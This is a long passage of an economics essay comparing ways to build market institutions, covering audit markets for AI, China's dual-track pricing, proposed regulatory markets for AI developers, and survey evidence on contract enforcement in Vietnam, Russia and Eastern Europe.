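Polishchuk's main example is unpaid bills. Russian firms that ran short of cash stopped paying their suppliers, who then couldn't pay theirs. Once most firms did this, an unpaid bill no longer showed that a firm was failing, since its customers might simply not have paid it. The government couldn't tell which firms to let fail, and forcing everyone to pay would have stopped the economy. The government gave in within six months, firms learned to expect a rescue, and not paying became an institution. Thornton (1997) describes another substitute in *Restructuring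 Production Without Market Infrastructure*. Where nothing supports open markets, producers may build closed networks that they police themselves, and these networks are likely to stunt growth.

But people do replace standards. The doctors' match was built when nearly all medical students were men, and it worked badly for married couples who wanted two jobs in the same area. Roth and Elliott Peranson designed a new procedure, which has run the match since 1998. In *Market Design and Maintenance*, Roth (2023) compares the work to rewiring an old house after buying an electric car. He also reports that the match now has a new problem, because students can send far more applications than hospitals can read.

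The doctors escaped lock-in because one body ran the clearinghouse and could change the procedure for everyone at once. Russia's firms had no such body. Lock-in is therefore a stronger reason to give someone the power to revise the rules than to settle the rules early, because a designer's mistakes can get locked in too.

### Who shapes the rules

North says that people with bargaining power create formal rules, usually to serve their own interests rather than society as a whole. Polishchuk adds that firms that do well while rules are missing gain money and influence, which they use to block new rules or to shape the ones that are eventually made. In Polishchuk's view, Russia's most powerful interest groups were the ones that least wanted change. If that is right, it is best to write rules before anyone knows who will profit from them.

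Private interests can capture designers too, however. Economists advised California on the design of its deregulated electricity market, but according to Paul Joskow, quoted by McMillan, "private financial interests" often steered the decisions. North thought politics was a worse market than any economic one. A power company has a strong reason to study the rules for electricity auctions, while a voter has little, since one vote almost never decides anything.

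Early design therefore helps only if the lobbies are weaker early on. That may be true of compute futures, where trading has barely begun and few firms can yet depend on a particular index. It is less likely to be true of AI audits, because the companies that auditors would examine grew large before there was much of an audit market. Anyone who starts designing institutions now will face lobbies that are already powerful.

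### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a strict audit costs $400,000 more than a lenient one. It saves the developer $100,000 in later repairs and saves other people $2 million in harm from the model. The strict audit is worth having, but the developer would lose $300,000 by ordering it. Giving the developer and auditor better information wouldn't help, because both may already understand these figures.

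Governments have sometimes dealt with such harm by creating a market that traders had no reason to create. In March 2002 Britain held an auction to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, with a budget of about $350 million. The government named a price per tonne, and companies said how much they would cut for it. The government then lowered the price round by round until the bill matched the budget. McMillan reports that the companies committed to cuts of 4 million tonnes, twice what the government had predicted from their earlier statements.

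The design has to include inspection. New Jersey ended its trade in smog-forming emissions in 2002, after six years. The state had cut back on inspections and asked polluters to measure and report their own emissions, and some people suspected them of underreporting. An AI audit that relies on the developer's own test results has the same weakness.

Ordinary liability law makes companies pay for the harm they do, without any new institution, when victims can show who hurt them and the company can afford to pay. It works less well if a criminal used the model, if the harm is spread thinly over millions of people, or if the damage exceeds the company's total assets.

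### Strict and lenient auditors

George Akerlof's article *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. If buyers can't spot a lemon (a bad car), they will pay only an average price for any used car. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

The same can happen with audit reports. Suppose a strict audit costs the auditor $500,000 and a lenient one $100,000. If customers and insurers could tell them apart, a strict report would bring the developer $700,000 in extra business and a lenient one $150,000. They can't, and they guess that half of all reports are strict. Any report is then worth the average, $425,000, and no developer will pay more. A strict auditor would lose at least $75,000 on every job, so strict auditors leave. Once customers and insurers learn that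 only lenient reports remain, the price falls to $150,000 or less. The market has lost audits that were worth $200,000 more than they cost.

In this example, strict auditors can cover their costs only if readers believe that at least 64% of reports are strict. Even then, strict auditing might not last. If readers believed 70% were strict, a report would sell for $535,000, earning a strict auditor $35,000 and a lenient one $435,000. A used car's quality is already fixed when its owner sells it, but an auditor can choose to be less thorough on the next audit to earn the larger profit.

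Sellers of used cars and other products have found ways around the problem, including warranties. A warranty works when the buyer will notice a fault fairly soon, can show that the seller is responsible, and can collect. GPU renters can often do all three, so it makes sense for providers to promise refunds for downtime. An auditor could also promise to pay if a model it approved caused serious harm, but the harm might come years later, after several updates to the model, and might cost far more than a small firm could pay.

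A brand works through reputation, so its effect also depends on the chance that a lenient audit is exposed. In the example, a lenient audit saves the auditor $400,000. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the auditor will stay strict only if exposure would cost it at least $8 million in future profits. A large firm with many clients might have that much to lose, but a new one wouldn't. Reputation alone would therefore favour a few big auditors, who might then write the profession's rules to suit themselves.

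The third reply is the certifier, a body that vouches for auditors. A certifier helps if it can judge audit quality more easily than readers can, for example by repeating a sample of audits or by giving auditors a model with planted flaws. It helps less if auditors can choose a lenient one, because readers then have to judge the certifiers. A certifier also needs to know what it is certifying. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024) points out that nobody has settled what an AI audit should examine, and warns that audit quality could fall without clear regulation. Brundage and colleagues note that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries.

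Telling good audits from bad ones is still a problem when the government is in charge. Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled a government that wants to encourage AI auditing but can't tell high-quality auditors from low-quality ones. They found it "alarmingly easy" to set rewards that prevent a sustainable market from forming. A regulator does have an advantage over a private certifier, because the law can give it the power to demand an auditor's working papers. Calls to license AI auditors make most sense if the regulator gets that power.

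### Designing ahead of trade

Institutions have rarely come first in past reforms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no post-communist country built its institutions before freeing its markets, so the argument for that order cannot be disproved. It adds that waiting for institutions could easily have meant no reform at all. Polishchuk, who blames much of Russia's trouble on missing institutions, reports that the reformers considered a gradual transition guided by the state but rejected it because the Soviet state had collapsed and no one was left to guide it.

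Designers may also lack the knowledge to write good rules. Murrell (1993), in *What is Shock Therapy?*, criticised the rapid reformers for assuming that experts knew how to create market institutions and could do so easily. Anyone who wants to write the rules for AI audits in advance makes a similar assumption. McMillan, though a market designer, thought that most market rules develop spontaneously. At the Makola market in Accra, Ghana, stallholders who had no legal title to their stalls inherited, rented and sold them anyway, and respected traders known as "queen mothers" settled disputes. But Makola's traders worked side by side, so they could watch one another, and they typically took in a few dollars a day, so they had little to gain from a single fraud.

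*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the newsletter fathomai, says that every recognised assurance profession grew out of long experience, and that its institutions usually came in response to market failures and crises. Supporters of early design can accept that history but object to waiting for crises, because a serious AI failure could hurt many people who never bought or sold anything in the market.

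## The case for letting private rules grow under public supervision

A government can set a few requirements, let private bodies compete to work out the remaining rules, and revise the requirements as the market grows. This lets it act before a crisis, even if it doesn't know enough to write all the rules in advance. The best-known precedent is China's economic reform, and the most detailed version for AI is a proposal called regulatory markets.

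### China's two prices

China's economy grew by about 9% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, although it had neither the rule of law nor secure private property. Qian (2002), in *How Reform Worked in China*, credits "transitional institutions", imperfect arrangements that suit a country's starting conditions and can later give way to better ones. Qian argues that these institutions succeed when they make the economy more efficient and also benefit the people in power, who then have no reason to block them.

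Qian's simplest example is dual-track pricing. A state mine still had to deliver its planned quota at the planned price, but it could sell anything beyond the quota at the market price.

Suppose the plan tells a mine to sell 100 tonnes of coal to a steel mill at $20 a tonne. Each tonne costs the mine $15 to dig and is worth $50 to the mill. The mine could dig another 50 tonnes at $30 each, and a brickworks values them at $45 each, but the plan forbids the sale. If the market price would be $40, the three gain the following amounts:

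| | Plan only | All coal at $40 | Dual track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | $500 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Steel mill | $3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Brickworks | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Total | $3,500 | $4,250 | $4,250 |

Freeing all the coal at once adds $750 in total but costs the mill $2,000, so the mill will fight the reform. The dual track adds the same $750 and nobody loses. The quota acts as a fixed payment from the mine to the mill, so it doesn't change the mine's decision about the 101st tonne, which costs $30 and sells for $40.

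The plan may also have sent coal to the wrong users. If the mill values some of its coal at only $25 a tonne, it should be free to resell that coal at $40, which earns it $20 a tonne instead of $5. Chinese farmers could similarly buy grain on the market to fill their quotas.

*Reform without Losers*, by Lau, Qian and Roland, models this system formally and finds that the state must keep enforcing the plan if nobody is to lose. In the example, the mine earns an extra $20 on every quota tonne it secretly sells on the market. *The Transition to a Market Economy*, by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), models a partial reform in which private firms can offer any price but state firms can pay only the state price. It shows that supplies can flow to private firms even when state firms value them more. Under those rules, a tonne worth $50 to the mill would go to the brickworks, which values it at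 $45, because the mill can't outbid it.

China seems to have kept most quotas in force. According to Qian, the state bought 47.8 million tonnes of grain from farmers in 1978 and 50.5 million in 1988, while the total harvest rose from 305 million to 394 million. Planned deliveries of coal rose by about 30% between 1981 and 1989, while market sales more than doubled. These figures show that a market can grow quickly beside a plan, but some people may still have lost, and Qian counts the diversion of supplies among the system's drawbacks. Some economists instead attribute China's growth to its starting point, when over 70% of its workers were still on farms.

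The planned track then shrank from 97% of retail sales in 1978 to 31% in 1989, and it covered about 7% of consumer goods sales in 1996. Governments also compensated people who stood to lose when it ended. Guangzhou, for example, spent 113 yuan per urban resident in 1990 while it was withdrawing food coupons.

Reform of the largest state firms failed, however. The Communist Party chose their managers, and no one found a reform that made the firms efficient and let the Party keep that control. This is a serious limit on Qian's method, which gives people in power a veto over reform.

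AI markets have no central plan whose quotas could be preserved, so the nearest equivalent is to exempt whatever already exists. When China began requiring real names for bank deposits in April 2000, it applied the rule only to new deposits, and savers could still withdraw old ones anonymously. A government could apply a new audit standard only to models released after a certain date. Developers would object less, but older models would stay in use without meeting the standard.

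### Staged and all-at-once reform

Roland (2003), in *Transition*, compares the gradual approach with the "Washington consensus", the view that post-communist countries should free prices, stabilise their currencies and privatise firms as fast as possible. Roland prefers the gradual approach but admits that the comparison may look biased, because it sets the consensus as it stood around 1990 against a rival view whose supporters had ten more years of events to learn from.

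Roland and the consensus differ most over uncertainty. The consensus held that economists knew what worked, so delay only postponed the gains. Roland thinks a large reform can turn out very well or very badly, so it is valuable to be able to reverse it. Suppose a reform is equally likely to gain a country $10 billion or lose it $12 billion. On average it loses $1 billion. If the government can try the reform first and reverse a failure after losing $2 billion, the average becomes a gain of $4 billion.

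Letting private rules grow under public supervision only works if failures are small and reversible. An exchange can replace a bad definition of a GPU-hour in next year's contracts. But if a lenient audit lets a developer publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

Supporters of fast reform have two main replies. The first is that reforms depend on one another, which is why Lipton and Sachs called the transition a seamless web. The second is that people who profit from a half-finished reform may block the rest of it. Roland answers that governments can choose the order of reforms. If they start with a popular reform that can't last without the next one, voters will support the next one to keep what they have gained.

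Roland also sees a contradiction between the two replies. If reforms can't work without each other, a half-finished reform is unstable and the country must go forward or back, so it can't get stuck halfway. I think this is only partly right, because a half-finished reform can work badly for most people and still last for years if the few who profit from it are powerful enough.

Both sides wanted institutions. Roland says the gradual approach needs a minimum set of institutions from the start, because they define the rules of the game, but they don't have to be perfect. In a VoxChina synopsis of a later book, Qian similarly asks for "appropriate and adequate" institutions, meaning ones that fit local conditions and are good enough to let markets and incentives work. Qian adds that most flawed institutions don't work at all, and that people can use China's special character as an excuse to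 delay reform.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments make AI companies buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

They think governments can't write technical requirements quickly enough to keep up with AI. They also object to leaving the job to industry standards bodies, because many of the choices, such as what counts as fair treatment in hiring, are political. The standards also often lack the technical detail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, tells a company to set objectives such as fairness and assess its impact on them, but lets the company decide how to measure fairness.

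Their main example is the risk that somebody uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government states the outcome it wants. At first this could be a general principle, such as high confidence that the best available attacks on a model won't help anyone make certain toxins. More precise measures could follow.

2. An expert group licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome. In this case they would be red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find ways around its safeguards.

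3. From an announced date, every developer of an advanced model must have a paid contract with one of them. The developer chooses which one and can switch.

4. The private regulator sets requirements for the developer, monitors it and penalises violations. Its authority comes from the contract and from the government, which can allow it to collect fines.

5. The government keeps checking the private regulators' results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of one that falls short, and the expert group updates the criteria as it learns.

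Private regulators would compete on price, convenience and method. One might check that facial recognition treats different groups alike by inspecting the training data, another by running statistical tests on the results, and a third by asking a panel of people to judge test cases. A country could license only the methods it trusts, and a company could pick a private regulator that several countries accept. Hadfield and Clark don't want private regulators to compete on how well they protect the public, since the licence is supposed to set the level of protection.

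In the vegetable market described earlier, the council would set how accurate the scales must be and require every stallholder to hire a licensed checker, but the checkers would work out how to test the scales. State laws that designate private verifiers of AI resemble this arrangement.

The scheme requires more advance design than China's dual track, which used a plan and agencies that already existed. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need new licensing systems, new ways to measure results and perhaps new agencies. Private regulators can start experimenting only after a legislature has agreed on a framework and created demand for their services.

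### How to pay a private regulator

Careful regulation costs more than careless regulation, so a government may have to pay for it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of a market for private regulators to compare two ways of paying. A *bounty* rewards a private regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant* payment goes to every private regulator, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

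In the model, AI companies compete in pairs to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how careful their regulator is before they decide how to behave.

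With a payment of 1.2 units, a private regulator's profit is as follows:

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, careless regulators always do better than careful ones. A larger bounty helps careful regulators only briefly. At 2 units, a careful regulator would earn 0.2 while every company was reckless. But companies would notice the careful regulator and behave, so it would have nobody to catch and would lose 1.

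The vigilant payment works in the bottom row, where careful regulation changes what companies do. If g is the payment and p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company, being careful pays when

g − 1 > gp², or g > 1/(1 − p²).

The p is squared because the regulator must catch both companies in the pair to keep its payment. If careless regulators catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being careful. If they catch half of them, the payment has to exceed 1.33.

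Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 private regulators and 50 companies that mostly copied their more successful peers and occasionally tried something new. They were most interested in cases where recklessness profits a company but leaves society worse off. In these cases, private regulators stayed careless and companies stayed reckless under bounties. Under vigilant payments, many private regulators became careful and companies became safer, but not all of them did. The top row of the table helps explain why. Once companies are safe whether or not their regulator is careful, a careless regulator keeps the payment and saves the cost of being careful, so regulators become less careful and recklessness can return.

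Bova and colleagues also simulated a government regulator that was always careful and as good as the private ones at catching unsafe companies. It ended recklessness in these cases, but it also slowed companies down where society would have gained from faster progress. Private regulators tended to give up in those situations because they couldn't earn the payment. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage of regulatory markets, though it depends on assuming that a government regulator could never learn to be less strict.

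How well regulatory markets work depends heavily on the risk to outsiders. In an illustration with large language models, Bova and colleagues assumed a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety. They concluded that, despite the high risk, a regulatory market would mostly bring overregulation, because in the basic model a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When they added harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from getting AI sooner, regulatory markets did much better.

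The result is useful even to people who don't want a regulatory market. Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system can act as a hidden bounty if it ranks the auditors who report the most unsafe behaviour as the most trustworthy. An auditor whose clients have become safe would then look worse than one whose clients are still reckless.

However, the model leaves out two of the main dangers. It matches companies with private regulators, so they can't shop around for a lenient one, and it doesn't include companies rewarding regulators for approving their systems. It also assumes that the government can find at least some of the unsafe behaviour that private regulators miss.

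### Judging the private regulators

Hadfield and Clark argue that a government would find it easier to oversee private regulators than to regulate AI companies directly. They are answering the objection that a government that can't judge whether an AI system is safe may not be able to judge a private regulator either. The government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could compare the regulators' data. It would check their results without having to invent the methods itself.

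That answer works well where results are easy to count. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars under different private regulators, or check a sample of a bank's transactions for money laundering. Rare disasters are harder to judge this way. If the chance of a serious failure is 1% a year under a good private regulator and 3% under a bad one, then over ten years the good one has a 90% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 74% chance, so the government learns little from a clean record.

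The government would learn more by planting flaws, as a certifier of auditors could. If it planted 20, a private regulator that catches 60% of flaws would find about 12, and one that catches 20% would find about 4. But officials can only plant flaws they know how to make, and the most worrying flaws may be ones nobody has thought of. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still have to recruit more technical experts of their own. So a government needs some technical knowledge to supervise private regulators, though less than it would need to write all the rules itself.

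The other worry is that developers will choose the least demanding private regulator. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, and in some older markets competing inspectors did become lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. They add that private regulators would have a reason to expose rivals who win business by cheating, but recognise that the regulators might collude.

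The threat is less convincing when there are few customers. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers of a particular type of AI couldn't support a competitive market of private regulators. Even if six developers shared three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income. The government would also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left only two regulators to oversee all six developers. The scheme therefore suits the many companies that use AI in hiring or banking better than the few that build the most advanced models.

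Hadfield and Clark warn against weak supervision, which they blame for failures in two other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the American aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. A sceptic could reply that such supervision is often weak because it costs money every year and voters notice it only when it fails. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers' fees would cover much of the cost of the private regulators, but the government would still have to pay for its own checks and be willing to act on what it found.

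## Can firms enforce contracts without courts? Evidence from transition economies

Private firms grew quickly in Vietnam, Russia and Eastern Europe while the courts there were still weak or hard to use. Their experience bears on the first of the five points of disagreement, whether traders can enforce bargains themselves. Economists who surveyed these firms in the 1990s often studied trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. A supplier that can't go to court needs some other reason to expect payment.

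### Trade credit in Vietnam

In *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, McMillan and Woodruff (1999) surveyed 259 non-state manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997. Most of the firms were less than four years old, and the median firm had 32 employees. Ninety-one percent of the managers said a court could not enforce a contract with a customer. Yet customers paid an average of 38% of the bill after delivery, and about a fifth of them paid all of it then. Some paid for each order when the next one arrived.

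McMillan and Woodruff compared 224 of these customer relationships to see who got credit, allowing for differences between industries. Customers got credit for 13 percentage points less of the bill if the supplier's main competitor was in the same neighbourhood, presumably because they could more easily leave a debt unpaid and buy from the competitor. After two years of trading, a customer got 14 points more credit than a new one. Suppliers who talked at least monthly with the customer's other suppliers gave about 19 points more. Hearing about a customer from a relative made no reliable difference.

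Gossip can help a supplier learn which customers are reliable and threaten bad customers with the loss of several suppliers at once. The information should become less useful as the supplier gets to know the customer, but the threat should last. Visits to a customer before the first sale, which only provide information, added 10 points of credit after one year of trading and almost nothing after three. Regular gossip still added 19 points after four years. McMillan and Woodruff take this as a sign that suppliers used their networks to punish customers who didn't pay.

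The evidence has some weaknesses. Only about 27 of the 224 relationships involved such regular gossip, and a supplier who has already given generous credit has more reason to ask around. The firms were also members of a chamber of commerce, so they were probably more successful than average.

Gossip also had limited reach. It was associated with 27 points more credit for Vietnamese customers but made no measurable difference for foreign ones. Small firms relied on it, but larger firms apparently didn't.

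Most of the goods were simple, and in three-quarters of the relationships the supplier sold the same product to other customers. Credit typically lasted a month. Short credit is easier to support, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a customer buys $10,000 of goods every month, pays a month late, and earns $1,000 a month more with this supplier than it could with another. It could keep $10,000 by walking away, so it should pay only if it expects at least ten more months of trade. With six months' credit, it would owe $60,000 and would need to expect five more years. If it would also lose two other suppliers of equal value through gossip, 20 months would be enough.

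### What courts add

The Vietnamese survey couldn't show what courts contribute, because hardly any firms could use them. *Courts and Relational Contracts* (Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff, 2002) reports a similar survey, conducted in 1997, of 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, where the courts worked to some extent. The share of managers who said courts could enforce a contract ranged from 55% in Ukraine to 87% in Romania.

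Relationships still did most of the work. Customers whom a supplier had found through other firms, or who were friends or relatives, paid about 15 points more of the bill on credit. Belief in the courts added only about 5 points on average, but the effect varied greatly with the relationship:

| Relationship | Extra credit if the supplier believed in the courts |
|---|---|
| Two months old or less | 17 points |
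| More than a year old | 5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Each side could replace the other within a week | 10 points |
| Each side would need more than a week | 1 point (not statistically significant) |

Courts are of little help to a supplier who knows a customer well, or whose customer has nowhere else to go, but they help much more when the customer is a stranger. Firms also avoid suing partners they want to keep. In Poland, the relationship ended in 98% of the disputes that went to court, compared with 78% of those that didn't.

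Johnson and colleagues then asked managers whether they would buy from an unknown firm that undercut their current supplier by 10%. Among managers who believed in the courts, 14% would reject the offer outright, against 22% of those who didn't. The gap was larger for custom-made goods (21% against 33%), where a bad supplier is harder to replace, than for standard goods (13% against 16%).

Refusing a cheaper supplier can be sensible, but a firm that spends $500,000 a year on an input gives up $50,000 a year to stay with a partner it knows. The newcomer, which may be the better producer, doesn't get a first order. In Vietnam, where courts were almost useless, only 29% of managers would have switched completely to the cheaper firm, compared with 50% in the five post-communist countries. Private enforcement is therefore much better at sustaining existing relationships than at helping firms start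 new ones.

These results depend on what managers believed about courts, and managers who trust courts may differ in other ways. For example, people who say they trust others are sometimes more trustworthy themselves. If that explained the results, these managers' own suppliers should have given them more credit, but Johnson and colleagues found that the suppliers hadn't. In separate analyses of each country, however, the effect of courts on credit was statistically significant only in Slovakia.

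Even Poland, which had the best courts in the survey by most measures, scored only 2.9 out of 9 for fairness in an international ranking. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a country can build a useful, if imperfect, legal system in much less than a generation. That supports the case for designing institutions early, since even a mediocre court seems to make firms more willing to deal with strangers.

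### How Russian firms settled disputes

Hendley, Murrell and Ryterman (2000), in *Law, Relationships, and Private Enforcement*, found that Russian firms preferred to negotiate with one another but also used the courts. They used a 1997 survey of 328 industrial enterprises in six regions to test the belief, held by many journalists and scholars in the 1990s, that Russian firms relied on gangsters to enforce contracts. The firms were larger and older than those in the other surveys, with a median of 300 employees, and most dated from Soviet times.

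The same survey shows how common each method was. Some of the figures come from a companion paper, *A Regional Analysis of Transactional Strategies of Russian Enterprises*, which reports ranges across the six regions:

| Method | How many firms used it |
|---|---|
| Meetings between lower-level managers, over problems with suppliers | 60% to more than 80% |
| Partial prepayment, in a sample purchase | 65% to 85% |
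| Suing a customer who hadn't paid, or threatening to | 61% |
| Telling other firms about a bad customer, or threatening to | 40% to 55% |
| Asking a business association for help with a supplier | 4% |
| Hiring a private enforcer against a supplier | 3% |

Meetings worked well, with an average score above 7 out of 10 in every region, but they require partners who know each other and want to keep trading. Prepayment suits strangers better. It protects the seller completely, but the buyer has to trust the seller to deliver. Managers said sellers asked for a smaller share in advance as the two sides became more comfortable with each other.

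Prepayment also needs working banks. In Barnaul, a Siberian city, payments took about eight days to arrive within the region and two weeks to reach another region, and sellers there demanded prepayment less often and bartered more. Barter can protect both sides if they exchange goods at the same time, but firms usually added a surcharge of 15% to 20%, and a firm could need five or more trades to get something useful. Firms also bartered because they had no cash or wanted to avoid tax, so barter was only partly a substitute for courts.

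Gossip was popular but less effective than meetings. Hendley and colleagues suggest that defaults were so common that customers had little to fear from a bad reputation. The reputation model assumes that traders will refuse to deal with anyone they hear has cheated, but a Russian supplier that refused every customer with unpaid bills might have had few customers left.

The figure for private enforcers, 9 firms out of 328, is lower than the share that Johnson and colleagues found among their Russian firms, which was about 8%. In their sample, 17% of firms reported a dispute, and 48% of those had used an informal private agency to help resolve it. Their firms were also smaller. Private force probably mattered most to shopkeepers, and in one survey of Russian shops a third said that protection organisations enforced agreements. Some managers may also have hidden such dealings from interviewers.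 An enforcer can collect money from a stranger who doesn't care about gossip, but a client who hires one has little protection if the enforcer later demands more.

Firms later used the courts even more. Russia's commercial courts decided more than twice as many cases in 2000 as in 1994. Gans-Morse (2012), in *Threats to Property Rights in Russia*, found that by then firms rarely turned to criminal rackets or private security agencies for protection and used formal legal institutions extensively.

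Heavy use of courts doesn't prove that they were fair. In *Corruption and Commercial Courts in Russia*, Gustafsson Kurki disputes the claim that firms relied on the law, arguing that they went to court because they could bribe the judges. Hendley and Murrell replied that firms can use a court without trusting it, and that the same data could mean firms saw less corruption in the courts than elsewhere. All three agree that firms used the courts, so the surveys are better evidence that courts were useful to the firms that sued than that they treated both parties fairly.

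Courts and reputation may also strengthen each other. In 2008 the political scientist Timothy Frye presented 500 Russian businesspeople with hypothetical deals that differed in price, the partner's reputation and the chance of using the courts. *Promoting Property Rights in Russia* reports that a good reputation encouraged trade more than a 15% discount did. Courts encouraged trade too, and courts and reputation worked as complements. If this holds more widely, a state can build courts without displacing the informal enforcement that firms already have.

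### Private bodies and their other uses

Gossip works badly among firms that don't know one another. In *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order* (2000), McMillan and Woodruff explain how organisations such as trade associations and credit bureaus can take its place. Like the private judge in the model of medieval fairs, an association can keep a record of cheats for its members to consult. It can also coordinate punishment, so members know when to stop dealing with someone.

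The five-country survey gives this some support. Firms were most likely to belong to trade associations where confidence in the courts was lowest. 74% of the Russian firms and 67% of the Ukrainian ones were members, compared with 29% of the Polish ones. Some associations may have been left over from the planned economy, but new firms joined about as often as privatised ones in every country except Slovakia. Members of associations that offered arbitration or information about trading partners gave about 4 points more credit and were 7 to 8 points less likely to reject the cheaper, unknown supplier. So an association can help firms open new relationships, which gossip rarely does.

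Other surveys are less encouraging. Vietnamese firms in such associations gave no more credit than other firms, and few large Russian enterprises asked an association for help. An association's threats are also less effective when customers can buy elsewhere. Christopher Woodruff's 1998 study of Mexico's shoe industry describes how manufacturers shared information about shops that didn't pay. Once Mexico opened its market to imports, shops had less to fear from losing their Mexican suppliers because they could buy foreign shoes.

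McMillan and Woodruff warn that a private body with the power to punish cheats may also use it to exclude rivals or fix prices. Suppose 20 cloth suppliers agree to refuse any customer who doesn't pay. They can also refuse any customer who buys from a cheaper newcomer, and expel any member that cuts its price. If a member could earn an extra $30,000 a year by cutting its price but would lose $100,000 a year if expelled, it will keep its price high.

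Outsiders may find it hard to tell these uses apart, since a blacklisted customer may have failed to pay or may only have bought from the wrong firm. A competition authority could investigate, but private bodies are most useful in countries whose courts can't collect debts, and those countries will probably also struggle to break up cartels.

### Why some Russian exchanges governed themselves

Russian brokers opened hundreds of commodity exchanges in the early 1990s, and markets in shares and currency futures soon followed. Frye's *Brokers and Bureaucrats* (2000) uses interviews and surveys to compare five Russian markets, including general and specialised commodity exchanges. Brokers in only some of these markets managed to share information and enforce their own rules. They all worked in the same country with the same weak courts, so neither Russian culture nor the national legal system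 can easily explain the differences between markets.

Frye's explanation is mainly about state policy. High taxes gave brokers a reason to hide their trades, and a broker who hides trades from the tax inspector usually has to hide them from the exchange too. Suppose a broker makes $1,000 on a trade and values the exchange's arbitration at $300. At a tax rate of 10%, hiding the trade saves only $100, so the broker reports it. At 60%, hiding it saves $600, so the broker hides it and the exchange loses the information it needs to settle disputes and spot cheats.

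Rivalry between government agencies also mattered. An agency competing with others for control of a market had more reason than one without rivals to give the brokers' own association some authority, because doing so could win it allies, as happened with shares.

Frye compared only five markets, which traded very different things, so he couldn't isolate the effect of taxes or of rivalry. Still, his comparison is evidence against the idea that self-government appears wherever the state stays away. Brokers governed themselves best when the state's policies made it worthwhile to be open with one another, and an association with official backing could threaten its members with penalties beyond a damaged reputation.

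### Four conditions to check

Together these studies suggest four conditions for private enforcement, which somebody could check in any market.

1. Few enough traders for news to reach them. Take ten recent breaches and ask the firms that the offender would be most likely to approach next whether they have heard. If most haven't, the market needs an association or a public register to spread the news. Foreign traders deserve a separate check, because local gossip may not reach them.

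2. Repeat dealing that is worth more than cheating. Compare what a trader could gain by breaking its largest current contract with the profit it expects from that partner, and from anyone else who would stop dealing with it. A firm that orders every month on short credit will usually pass. A firm that makes one very large deal every few years may not.

3. Breaches that others can see and judge. Give the facts of a dispute to several traders who weren't involved, and see whether they agree on who broke the bargain. They should agree about an unpaid bill more often than about the quality of a custom-made part. Breaches must also be uncommon enough for a bad record to stand out, and traders must be able to open their records to one another without risking a large tax bill.

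4. Entry that is hard for cheats but open to honest newcomers. Find out how long an expelled trader needs to find new partners or to start again under another name. Then count how many new firms won a first customer in the past year, and whether they had to offer a large discount to do it. The two aims conflict, because a newcomer with no record looks the same as a cheat with a new name. A working court reduces the conflict, since a firm that can sue a stranger has less need to know the stranger's past.

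## Do new owners demand good law? Russia, Poland and the Czech Republic

Firms that can't rely on the courts can ask the government for better ones. Several economists who worked on Russia's privatisation expected the new owners to do that. In *Establishing Property Rights* (1995), Andrei Shleifer argues that contracts become easier to enforce once politicians lose control of firms, because private owners then have a reason to lobby for suitable rules. He and Robert Vishny wrote in 1998 that institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around".

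*Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny 1993) gives a practical reason for starting with ownership, which is that politicians were the main threat to good management. Politicians paid state firms subsidies, and in return the firms hired too many people and built plants in the wrong places. Private owners would oppose such interference because they would pay for it through higher taxes and lower profits. Fast privatisation would also create many supporters of reform at once, while a slow programme might stop altogether.

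### Russia's new owners

From October 1992 Russians could pick up a privatisation voucher for 25 rubles, about five American cents, and use it to bid for shares in state firms. They had collected nearly 97% of the vouchers by the end of January. But before each auction, the firm's own managers and workers could buy shares on special terms. In 78% of the firms that had registered as companies by July 1993, they chose the option that let them buy 51% of the votes far below market value. Boycko and colleagues defend these terms as a concession needed to get the programme through a parliament in which managers' and workers' lobbies were strong.

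By July 1994 Russia had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises into joint-stock companies. The programme was popular, and regions that had sold more of their industry gave President Yeltsin more support in a referendum in April 1993. Boycko and colleagues admit that reform-minded regions may have been more likely both to sell industry and to support Yeltsin. Even if privatisation did increase his support, that would not show that new owners wanted better courts.

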